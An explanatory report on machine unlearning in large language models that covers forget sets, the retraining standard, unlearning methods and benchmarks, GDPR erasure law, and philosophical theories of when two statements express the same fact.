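# What counts as the same piece of knowledge when a model is told to forget it

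## What a request to forget asks of a model

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some specified data, knowledge or ability. This report is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on enormous collections of text. Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. Most early work had a legal motive, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026). European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and some will invoke it after a company has trained a model on their data.

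Requests to forget have since multiplied. Authors and newspapers want their copyrighted text removed, and developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. According to *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a data owner expects three things: that the model will not reproduce the text, that it cannot answer questions about it, and that nobody can detect that the text was in the training data. The last expectation matters, for example, to a patient whose record was used to train a diagnostic model, because anyone who can show that the record was there can connect the patient with the disease.

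### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model receives text and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the word that came next gets a slightly higher probability. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them. If the training texts mention often enough that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German, the adjustments add up until "German" is the most likely continuation of "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes this process as a step-by-step rise in the probability of each fact, with some of the gain fading as training continues.

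A fact can be in a model more or less firmly. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well models recall scholarly references and found that recall rises along an S-shaped curve with the size of the model and how much its training data covers the topic. At the bottom of the curve, the models make up plausible references. Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that it is very likely to give the right answer across the ways people might ask.

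An administrator can remove a fact from a database by deleting the row that holds it. A language model has no such row, as Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) show in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that stand for each word. For each model, the researchers took 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly and searched for a minimal set of layers that still produced the answer. To test a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they let a few layers work on her name and gave the others numbers from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers that had received the Gates numbers.

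One layer was hardly ever enough. The average route had about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial conversion of words into numbers, and it often skipped layers. The search also found a second route to the same answer in 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, which complicates deleting a fact. Hochman and colleagues are unsure whether the models normally use these second routes, which may be left over from training. Even an unused route may matter once someone has blocked the main one, because earlier work they cite found that when researchers switch off one component of a model, others can take over its function. The same layer also helps recall many facts, so it is hard to damage one fact and spare the rest.

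The training data are no easier to search. A single piece of knowledge may come from many documents, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Target, forget set, retain set

An invented fact, "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross", helps to distinguish four terms that recur in this field. It comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), which studies families that exist only in its dataset. Suppose a model has trained on several documents about this family, and Camila asks the developer to make the model forget who her child is.

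The target is what someone has asked the model to forget, before anyone decides how far that extends. Here it is the fact about Camila's child. The forget set is the training examples whose influence the developer tries to remove, such as three web pages that mention mother and son. The retain set is the rest of the training data.

Turning a target into a forget set takes work and judgement. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that every unlearning method needs somebody to first identify the knowledge and write it down as data, and that this step determines what the method can be expected to remove. The obvious source is the original training text, but developers often disclose it only in part or not at all. Many researchers therefore teach a model new material and then try to remove it, which guarantees that the model was trained on the material but also changes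 the model. Jin and colleagues instead have the model itself write texts about the target, which they use as a synthetic forget set. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed more than 180 papers for *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, report that a request about a person or a book also usually becomes a set of passages.

The retain set is also a problem because, taken literally, it runs to trillions of words, so researchers use a stand-in. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which aimed to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two existing models, used Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia text. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that choosing what to keep in effect defines what must be forgotten. For example, a developer who lists Camila's marriage among the facts to keep has already decided that it is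 not part of the target.

Under the fourth term, the retraining standard, unlearning succeeds if the model is indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Because two training runs on the same text start from different random numbers and end with different weights, the comparison is between the range of models that unlearning might yield and the range that retraining might yield. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, separate an exact version, in which the two ranges coincide, from approximate versions that allow a stated gap. One popular approximate version requires any property one might check for to appear with nearly the same probability in both ranges.

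A model can meet this standard and still name Camila's child. If a fourth web page outside the forget set mentions Wyatt, a model retrained without the three listed pages may well have learned the fact from it. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that where the retrained model answers correctly, the unlearned one should too, since the standard removes only what the model knew because of the forget set. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right goal. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for it, while Triantafillou and colleagues would rename it "untraining".

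Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, and outside auditors seldom have the data to do it. In practice, developers adjust the finished model instead.

### Five ways to adjust a finished model

Yoon and colleagues sort the methods into five families, with the warning that a single system may combine several.

The most direct approach is to lower the probability of the target answer. Gradient ascent does this by running training in reverse, changing the weights so that "Wyatt Ross" becomes less likely after "Camila Flores's child is". Because this easily damages the model's other output, developers often train on the retain set at the same time, or use a variant called negative preference optimization, which limits how far the model drifts from its original state.

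Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called CUT, better known in its later form, RMU. It distorts those numbers when the input concerns a hazardous subject and keeps them near their old values on harmless text.

Overwriting replaces the old answer with another one. The developer might train the model to name some other person as Camila's child. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich swapped the distinctive names in the Harry Potter novels for unrelated ones and trained a model on the result. The model then still answers questions about the subject, but its answers may be false.

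Training a model to refuse is even simpler. Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and trained the model to give that reply.

Filtering leaves the weights unchanged and acts only when the model is used. An instruction placed before the user's question can tell the model to avoid a subject, or a separate program can block questions and answers that touch on it. Anyone who gets the model without the filter has the original model.

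None of the five guarantees a match with a retrained model. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the request. A filter may be enough for a company that only needs its customer-service chatbot to avoid a subject, but it isn't enough for a company about to publish its model's weights.

### What else counts as the same fact

Camila's request names one fact about two people, but the developer still has to decide what else counts as that fact. There are at least five candidates, and success would mean something different for each.

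| What the developer takes the target to be | The model has forgotten when |
|---|---|
| The sentence "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" | it no longer produces those words |
| The family tie, also from the other end: "Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores" | it also cannot name Wyatt's mother |
| The family tie in any language: "El hijo de Camila Flores es Wyatt Ross" | it also fails when the question comes in Spanish |
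| Anything that implies the tie, such as the pair "Camila's husband is Xavier" and "Wyatt's father is Xavier" | it has also lost at least one fact of the pair |
| Skill at working out family trees | it cannot work out such ties even for a family that the user describes |

Suppose the developer runs gradient ascent on the English sentence and tests the result. The model produces nonsense when asked in English for Camila's child, and it also fails to name Wyatt's mother. It still answers "Wyatt Ross" when asked for Camila's child in Spanish, and in either language it names Xavier Ross as both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A developer who wanted to remove only the English sentence, or the link in English from both ends, can report success. A developer who also counts translations cannot, nor can one who worries that a curious neighbour will put the husband and the father together. The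 model's weights are the same in every case. The verdicts differ because the developers apply different standards of sameness, meaning rules for which words, statements or abilities count as the target.

The candidates are not exactly equivalent. "Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores" adds that Camila is a woman, which "child" leaves open. Wu and colleagues therefore have a rule for inferring "child" from "mother", but the reverse inference also requires knowing her sex. The Spanish sentence adds that Wyatt is male, because *hijo* means "son". The pair about Xavier does not mention any tie between Camila and Wyatt. It implies the target only under a rule that Wu and colleagues adopt for their invented families, that the children of a woman's husband are also her children.

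Removing the model's skill at family trees would protect Camila very little, since her neighbour can make the same inference without a computer, and it would make the model much less useful to everyone interested in genealogy. For a hazardous subject, removing a broader ability can be worth the loss to other users. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget how to make a bomb should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well.

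Most requests about real people and things are less specific than Camila's. "Forget Stephen King", another example that Yoon and colleagues use, might mean forgetting facts about the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, still lists deciding what knowledge to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent challenges.

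### The common benchmarks

Researchers compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, shared collections of material to remove together with tests of whether it has gone. Four come up again and again:

- TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors.
- MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books.
- RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, has 200 famous real people as its targets.
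- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with multiple-choice questions.

MUSE, TOFU, RWKU and WMDP each score forgetting using a standard for what counts as the same knowledge. One part of MUSE gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the original wording, while another tests the model with questions about the content. TOFU checks whether the model still rates a rephrased true answer as more likely than a set of false ones. RWKU includes fill-in-the-blank tests, reversed questions and attempts to trick the model into answering. WMDP tests knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge or a component of it, on the theory that a model without it is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A developer who reports a good score on any of the four therefore also accepts that benchmark's definition of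 what the model was supposed to forget.

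## Removing data or removing content: the first choice

Before asking whether the Spanish sentence counts, Camila's developer has to settle whether the request defines its target by origin or by content. A request by origin covers what the model learned from a particular source, as in "remove whatever the model learned from my blog", while a request by content covers particular information, as in "make the model forget who my child is". The difference hardly matters if the child's identity appears only on the blog. If several documents mention it, a developer can fully meet one request and still fail the other.

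### One fact in three documents

Suppose three pages in the training data name Wyatt Ross as Camila's child: her blog, a school newsletter and a report in the local paper. Camila agreed to let the company train on the blog, but now she withdraws her consent. The company has no reason to drop the other two pages.

If the target is the blog, the forget set is one page. A model retrained without the blog is still trained on the newsletter and the paper, so it probably names Wyatt, and a correctly unlearned model should too. It should lose only what it could have learned from the blog alone, such as the name of Wyatt's hamster. If the target is the fact, the model must not name Wyatt, whichever page it learned the fact from.

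| After unlearning, the model | Camila withdrew her blog | Camila asked the model to forget the fact |
|---|---|---|
| names Wyatt but has lost the rest of the blog | success | failure |
| cannot name Wyatt and has lost the rest of the blog | failure: a retrained model could name him | success |
| cannot name Wyatt but still recites other parts of the blog | failure | success |
| names Wyatt and still recites other parts of the blog | failure | failure |

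The second row is the surprising one. By origin, a model can fail because it has forgotten too much.

### The retraining standard in symbols

The retraining standard makes a request by origin exact. In the notation that Yoon and colleagues use, D is the training data and F the forget set, so D∖F is what remains. Let R be a model that the developer trains from scratch on D∖F, and let U be the model that comes out of training on D and then unlearning F. Both depend on chance, so the standard compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

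Pr[U ∈ S] = Pr[R ∈ S]

S can stand for any property, for example "all models that name Wyatt as Camila's child".

Developers of large models can hardly ever achieve this, so most researchers allow a gap. The popular version has two tolerances, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. For every S, both of these must hold:

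Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

With both tolerances at zero, this is the exact version again. Take ε = 0.1, which makes e^ε about 1.105, and δ = 0.001. If 2% of retrained models would name Wyatt, then at most 2.3% of unlearned models may do so, because 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0231. The same limit applies when S is the set of models that cannot name him. If 98% of retrained models learn the fact from the newsletter and the paper, then 2% lack it, and at most 2.3% of unlearned models may lack it.

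Yoon and colleagues also allow other measures of the gap. A researcher may compare weights, or behaviour on a chosen range of prompts, provided that the comparison is with a retrained model. F is a list of documents, and none of these formulas has a term for what the documents say.

### Should "unlearning" mean only this?

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the word "unlearning" for requests by origin and use words such as "suppression", "editing" or "alignment" for the rest. They reason that a request by origin establishes what must be removed and how to judge the result, while a request by content establishes neither until somebody adopts a policy.

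Their example is the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Should a model that has to forget it also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Anyone who knows where the tower stands can work out the capital from that. The French president's official residence is also in Paris, which does not prove that Paris is the capital but would lead most people to guess it. The fact itself does not determine which related statements the model should also avoid. Yoon and colleagues think the main problem is that even a sharp boundary would express somebody's view of what the model ought to say, and no one could work out that view from the training data.

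They also blame the loose use of the word for misleading test results. Of the common benchmarks, TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. MUSE does so when it tests whether anyone can detect the deleted text, but not when it tests for wording or knowledge. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model. Some later researchers ran TOFU without its retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success. A model that refuses every question scores very well on such a test, even though a retrained model might have got some answers partly right.

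One of the five objections the paper considers is that "unlearning" already means making a model forget something, for whatever reason, and that removing a dangerous or unwanted topic is useful and often needs no access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues agree that it is useful. They object to using the same word for removing data and removing a topic because this suggests that both offer the same guarantee, when a developer who removes a topic has to make choices about scope that the training data do not determine.

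Yoon and colleagues accept that if a company only wants to control outputs, it is often enough that the model doesn't reveal the information. What remains in the weights can still matter to someone worried about harm, because testers can only try so many prompts, and the information may come back under other prompts or after further training. The influence of the forget set may also survive as a general ability, such as skill at mathematics.

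Retraining is also expensive, but a goal can be valid even if it is hard to reach. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, as long as they state what the substitute replaces.

The strongest objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants. It may make something up when it lacks evidence, and it will still give the right answer when the evidence survives elsewhere, as in Camila's case. Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences. They reply that removing a document's influence doesn't guarantee that the model will be truthful or silent, and that a model should be able to state what it learned from data the company is allowed to use. If the company still wants silence, it should call that a policy goal. This reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because if a company tells Camila that it has "unlearned"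 her blog, she will probably assume that the chatbot no longer names her son.

The last objection is that "unlearning" could stay as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find this compromise reasonable if each label comes with its own guarantee and test. It would give them most of what they want, because the harm they describe comes from testing one thing and claiming another.

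### The case for requests by content

The retraining standard requires someone to specify the forget set precisely. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a person who asks a company to delete all pictures of them from its training data. It is unclear whether this covers only pictures of the person alone, or also family photos and photos in which they walk past in the background. Origin is a clear criterion when a request names a source, such as a blog or a user account. But when it names a person, the developer has to select documents by what they show or say, and again has to decide where to draw the boundary.

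Bogen and colleagues also explain why deleting the right documents may not be enough. They distinguish observed information, which the training data contain outright, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in the data. If one text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No document states this, so there is none to delete. Retraining acts directly only on observed information. A model retrained without Susan's phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. More worryingly, a model retrained without a patient's records might infer the patient's illness from the records of similar people if a user supplies the patient's age and address.

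Blocking the output has the opposite weakness, because the information may still be in the weights. A filter may even need its own copy of Susan's number to recognise and block it. So Bogen and colleagues treat removing information from the training data and suppressing outputs as separate goals, neither of which achieves the other. They agree with Yoon and colleagues on this, but they put the usual name for retraining, the "gold standard", in quotation marks, and they suspect that in many cases the interested parties really care about suppression. They want judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts towards the goal a particular law sets, since no method can produce a model that does "everything but X".

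A more practical reason to accept requests by content is that most people cannot specify which data to remove. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, point out that regulators, business customers and ordinary users have never seen the training data, so they can say what a model should not know but cannot list the documents it learned this from. In one of their examples, an imaginary carmaker, Oudi, retires its A1 sedan and wants CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, to stop recognising it. An engineer without access to CLIP's training data collects photographs of the car and uses them as the forget set. The model should no longer recognise an A1 but should still recognise a car.

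Tan and Gong admit three problems with their kind of request. There is no retrained model to compare the result with. If someone asks a model to forget a public figure, it is unclear whether the model should also forget the figure's actions and works. The field also has no agreed measure of how much knowledge has been removed. They also argue that human memory similarly loses details and keeps general concepts. That may be a reason to build models that do the same, but it does not determine what a company owes someone like Camila.

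### What the weights cannot prove

A request by origin is precisely defined, but it is hard to check whether a developer has met it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that different training data can produce the same weights, so the weights alone may not show whether a particular document was used in training.

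Their argument starts from how training works. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes an adjustment for each one, and changes the weights by the average. Different batches can have the same average, just as 3 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 6. Suppose a dishonest company has logged the batch used at every training step and the weights that resulted. Camila withdraws her blog. For each step whose batch included the blog, the company searches its other data for a batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and writes that batch into the log instead.

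An auditor can check the log by recomputing each step. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors, and the forged steps may fall within that tolerance. The forged log describes a training run that never used the blog but ends in exactly the weights the company already had. If unlearning means having weights that someone could have reached without the blog, the company has unlearned it without changing the model.

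Thudi and colleagues compare unlearning to returning a borrowed block after building a Lego castle. Two friends have lent the builder identical blocks, and one wants his back. The builder could give him the other friend's spare and leave the castle as it is. This seems harmless if the blocks were already identical, but not if the builder painted them to match. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, so a developer has to show which algorithm it ran, and outsiders have to be able to check.

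Later work makes the fraud look difficult. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding errors, so a careful auditor would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that data mimicking a deleted example almost never occur by chance, although someone may still engineer them. These results help an auditor who has the full log, but not one who has only the finished weights.

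An auditor generally cannot compare a model with a retrained one, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead proposes a test of statistical independence that an auditor can run on the outputs. If the model also stays useful enough, passing the test implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

It is hard to say exactly what a request to remove content covers, but removing content is easier to check than removing data. Anyone can ask the model who Camila's child is, without needing a log or the training data. A right answer shows that the removal failed, although a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it succeeded.

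### When the purpose is consent

The purpose of a request usually decides whether to remove data or content. If the complaint is that a company used someone's data without permission, the remedy is to stop using the data, and filtering the model's outputs does not address the complaint. Bogen and colleagues add that it may not matter in such a case that the model can still draw conclusions about the person from data the company had permission to use. The model that still names Wyatt would then count as a success. Copyright complaints also often begin with unauthorised use, but they raise separate questions about how closely an output resembles the original.

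### When the purpose is privacy

Someone who wants to keep a fact private cares little about which page revealed it. The law that most unlearning papers cite is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 gives people a right to have an organisation erase personal data "concerning" them. This right seems to depend on what the data are about, but it applies only on certain grounds, several of which concern how the organisation got or used the data. A person can demand erasure if the organisation no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully, or if the person successfully objects to the processing. Withdrawing consent also works, but only where the organisation has no other legal ground for the processing.

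Camila could therefore have a strong claim against the use of her blog and a weak one against the use of the newspaper report. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists freedom of expression among the exceptions to the right, along with legal obligations, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since added a ground for erasure that depends heavily on where the data came from. It covers data that an organisation processed because of an allegation by, for example, someone convicted of stalking the person concerned, if the organisation has investigated and decided to take no further action.

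The GDPR defines personal data as any information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A text can therefore relate to someone in the legal sense without describing them. The trainee's answers were his personal data even though the exam was about accountancy.

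The Court went further in 2022, in case C-184/20 (text on BAILII). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. Although a name is not in itself sensitive, readers could often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it, and the GDPR has stricter rules for data about sexual orientation, health, political opinions and a few other matters.

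The GDPR restricts data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The Court refused to treat the two differently. It noted that the GDPR describes health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the stricter rules. Data therefore count as sensitive even if they disclose a person's sexual orientation only indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

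The ruling concerned publishing names on a website and did not address what an AI company must erase. But its reasoning makes it hard to define a private fact by a single sentence. A man who asks a company to make its model forget that he is gay gains little if the model still names his husband, and under the ruling the husband's name is also sensitive data about him. Whether he can have it erased depends on the grounds and exceptions in Article 17. According to Bogen and colleagues, California's regulators similarly treat information that a business infers about a consumer to build a profile as that consumer's personal information.

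Many unlearning researchers assume that Article 17 covers a trained model as well as its training data, but Bogen and colleagues describe this as very much up for debate. It is also unclear whether hiding a fact would be enough. In 2019 the Court required Google to keep certain links out of its search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the information from its storage. In October 2026 an adviser to the Court took a stricter view in a case about a baptism register, arguing that an entry that is crossed out but still legible has not been erased, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*. The Court had not yet ruled when Rijo wrote, and such opinions do not bind it. Neither case is about AI, but putting a filter on an otherwise unchanged model looks a lot like crossing out an entry and leaving it legible.

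The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One aim, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was to clarify the status of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), the position keeps the existing definition and would streamline the rules for training AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the changes create "massive loopholes for AI". The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so for now the existing definition and right to erasure apply.

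### When the purpose is safety

Choosing what to remove by its origin is least useful when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from users. A few documents are hazardous in themselves, and Bogen and colleagues cite the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most dangerous knowledge is latent. For example, a model can work out the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course, which nobody wants to delete. Users can also paste the missing information into a prompt and ask the model to explain it, which may undo the removal without any change to the weights.

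A developer with this purpose has to define the target by content, or by what the content enables people to do, and accept that the definition will be vague. Retraining the model without certain documents doesn't avoid this problem. If the developer leaves out the ten most dangerous papers on a virus, the new model may still piece the method together from textbooks, yet the removal would count as a perfect success if the target were defined by where the data came from.

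## Choosing a standard of sameness: what theories of content offer

A developer who agrees to remove content needs a rule for when two statements have the same content. Philosophers of language have argued about such rules for more than a century. They start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) calls a truism, that people can say the same thing in different words. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have said the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition. Both speakers believe it, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the language they use.

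Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and therefore about which sentences express the same one. Each theory gives Camila a rule she could write into her request. Suppose she also reviews restaurants under the name Marigold Finch. She wants the model to forget "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The table shows whether four of these rules count other statements as the same fact. If a rule does, the model has to forget those statements too.

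| Statement | Both are true in the same possible worlds | Both have the same parts in the same arrangement | Nobody could accept one and doubt the other | The same facts make both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wyatt Ross's parent is Camila Flores" | same | disputed | same | same |
| "Marigold Finch's child is Wyatt Ross" | same | same | different | same |
| "Wyatt Ross exists" | same, on one influential view of parenthood | different | different | different |

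### True in the same circumstances

A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. In some worlds Camila has no children, and in others she has five. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis defended the theory that a sentence's content is the set of worlds in which it is true. On this theory, two sentences have the same content if they are true in the same worlds. Bjerring and Schwarz explain in *Granularity problems* that this idea is appealing because learning something means excluding possibilities. Someone who hears that Bob is in Rome can rule out every world in which he is in Paris.

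The rule is attractive for Camila because it ignores wording, language and her pen name. Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that a name picks out the same person in every possible world, so swapping "Marigold Finch" for "Camila Flores" never changes the worlds in which a sentence is true.

If statements have the same content whenever they are true in the same possible worlds, then all statements that could not have been false have the same content. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every world, as is every other truth of mathematics. Under this rule, a developer asked to make a model forget one unpublished theorem would have to make it forget all of arithmetic too.

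Facts about family raise a problem too. Kripke also argued that nobody could have had different biological parents, since a child of other parents would have been somebody else. If he was right, Wyatt is Camila's child in every world where Wyatt exists. "Wyatt Ross exists" is then true in exactly the same worlds as the target, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would have to make the model forget that Wyatt exists.

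Stalnaker answered the problem about mathematics by arguing that someone who seems not to know a theorem actually doesn't know which proposition the sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) objects that a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes understands every word of the question. Stalnaker's answer wouldn't help with unlearning in any case. If what people learn from a proof is a fact about a sentence, then a request to forget the theorem becomes a request about wording, which the company was trying to avoid.

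### The same parts in the same arrangement

On another theory, propositions are made of parts. "Jason loves Patty" expresses a proposition made up of Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty, in that order. Camila's target would be ⟨Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross⟩. Researchers who work on unlearning often write facts as such triples, so this theory is the closest to their datasets.

The view that propositions have parts solves the problem with theorems, because statements about different things have different parts. "Wyatt Ross exists" does not have Camila as a part, so the model can keep it. In the version that goes back to Bertrand Russell, a name contributes only the person it names, so the statement about Marigold Finch is the same proposition as the target. But a dataset contains names rather than people, so Marigold and Camila will count as two women in it unless somebody has recorded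 that they are one.

Order is harder to deal with. A dataset may also contain ⟨Wyatt Ross, parent, Camila Flores⟩, which is a different triple but may express the same proposition. Orilia (2022) finds arguments for both answers in Russell's *Principles of Mathematics* (1903), though Russell decided that "above" and "below" stand for two relations. Their difference in meaning suggests two relations, but an aeroplane above a bird is the same situation as the bird below the aeroplane, which suggests only one.

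In 2000 Kit Fine turned this tension into a dilemma, which Dixon restates. Suppose that "loving" and "being loved by" are two relations. Then either the same fact can result from two different relations, or Dante's loving Bice Portinari is a different fact from Bice's being loved by Dante. Both options are hard to accept. Fine avoids the dilemma by denying that relations have a direction. On one way of working this out, a single relation holds between Camila and Wyatt, with Camila in the role of parent and Wyatt in the role of child. "Camila is Wyatt's parent" and "Wyatt is Camila's child" both describe that relation, but each starts with a different person.

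If the triples count as two facts, a developer can delete the first, keep the second, and report success, even though anyone who asks the model for Wyatt's parent will still get Camila's name. If they count as one fact, the developer has to delete both. Camila needs them to count as one fact, and she should say so in her request, because models often learn the two directions separately.

Structure can also separate statements that nobody would want to treat as different. Bjerring and Schwarz mention "3 < 9" and "9 > 3", as well as "it is raining" and its Russian equivalent, which literally means "goes rain". A request limited to statements with exactly the same structure would cover Camila's pen name but might miss a translation.

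### What a reader could doubt

Gottlob Frege, who wrote before Russell, based his test of sameness on what people can sensibly believe. Two sentences have the same content only if anyone who accepts one must immediately accept the other. By this test, "the morning star is the evening star" differs in content from "the morning star is the morning star", even though both names refer to Venus, because the ancient Babylonians had to discover that the first was true. The difference can matter in practice. You already know that your neighbour Mike is Mike, but learning that he is Jack the Ripper could save your life.

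Marigold Finch is Camila's pen name. Someone who does not know this can accept that Marigold's child is Wyatt Ross and still doubt that Camila's child is. By Frege's test these are two contents, so a model told to forget the one about Camila is allowed to keep the one about Marigold. That protects Camila only while the pen name hides her identity, because a colleague who knows that both names are hers can infer that Wyatt is her child.

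But suppose Camila wants the model to forget that Marigold Finch is Camila Flores. In Russell's version of the structured theory, this is the same proposition as "Camila Flores is Camila Flores", which there is no reason to hide. Both are also true in every world that contains her, so comparing them by possible worlds doesn't distinguish them either. Of the rules in the table, only Frege's does, so only Frege's can account for a request to forget who is behind a pseudonym.

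Nathan Salmon, who sides with Russell about names, replies that people believe a proposition under a "guise", so someone can believe the fact about Camila under one guise and fail to recognise it under another. A request could then specify the guise as well as the proposition. In practice this would work much like Frege's rule, and some philosophers think the two are equivalent in theory too.

Frege's test does not specify whose doubt counts. An algebra student may wonder whether *x* = ln *y* and *y* = e^*x* could differ in truth, while the teacher finds it obvious that they cannot.

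### What makes a statement true

In *Aboutness* (2014), Stephen Yablo keeps possible worlds but adds subject matter to a sentence's content. A sentence's subject matter is, roughly, the question it helps to answer. The question "How many stars are there?" groups worlds by how many stars they contain. Yablo further divides worlds by why a sentence is true or false in them. Two sentences can therefore be true in all the same worlds and still differ in content because they are about different things.

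Fine's version replaces whole worlds with states, which are smaller pieces of reality. A state makes a sentence true in his exact sense only if every part of the state is relevant to the sentence's truth. Franz's napping makes "Franz is napping" true in this sense, but Franz's napping while Daniel plays backgammon does not, because the backgammon is irrelevant.

The state that makes Camila's target true is her being Wyatt's parent. The same state makes it true that Wyatt is Camila's child, and it makes the version with her pen name true, so the model must forget both of those too. Wyatt's existence is a different state, so the model can keep that fact. Of all the rules, this one probably comes closest to what Camila would want.

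Subject matters can also help with vaguer requests, because they have parts. What happened in 1882 is part of what happened in the nineteenth century, and who Camila's child is would be part of who her relatives are. Someone who asks a model to forget Stephen King could name a subject such as "his private life" and leave "the plots of his novels" alone. Someone still has to specify which statements belong to which subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality, critics of a more abstract relative of Yablo's theory complain that it does not specify when two simple sentences share a topic.

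### Taking part of a statement away

Documents seldom state a private fact on its own. Suppose the school newsletter reports that "Camila Flores drove her son, Wyatt Ross, to the regatta", and the developer wants to remove the family tie and keep the rest. That requires an account of what "the rest" is. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar question when he asked what is left over if I subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm.

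Yablo treats this as a problem of logical subtraction. To subtract B from A, he first considers only the worlds where B is true. In those worlds, the remainder has the same truth value as A. He then identifies what distinguishes the ones where A is true from the ones where A is false. In worlds where B is false, the remainder is true if that same distinguishing feature is present.

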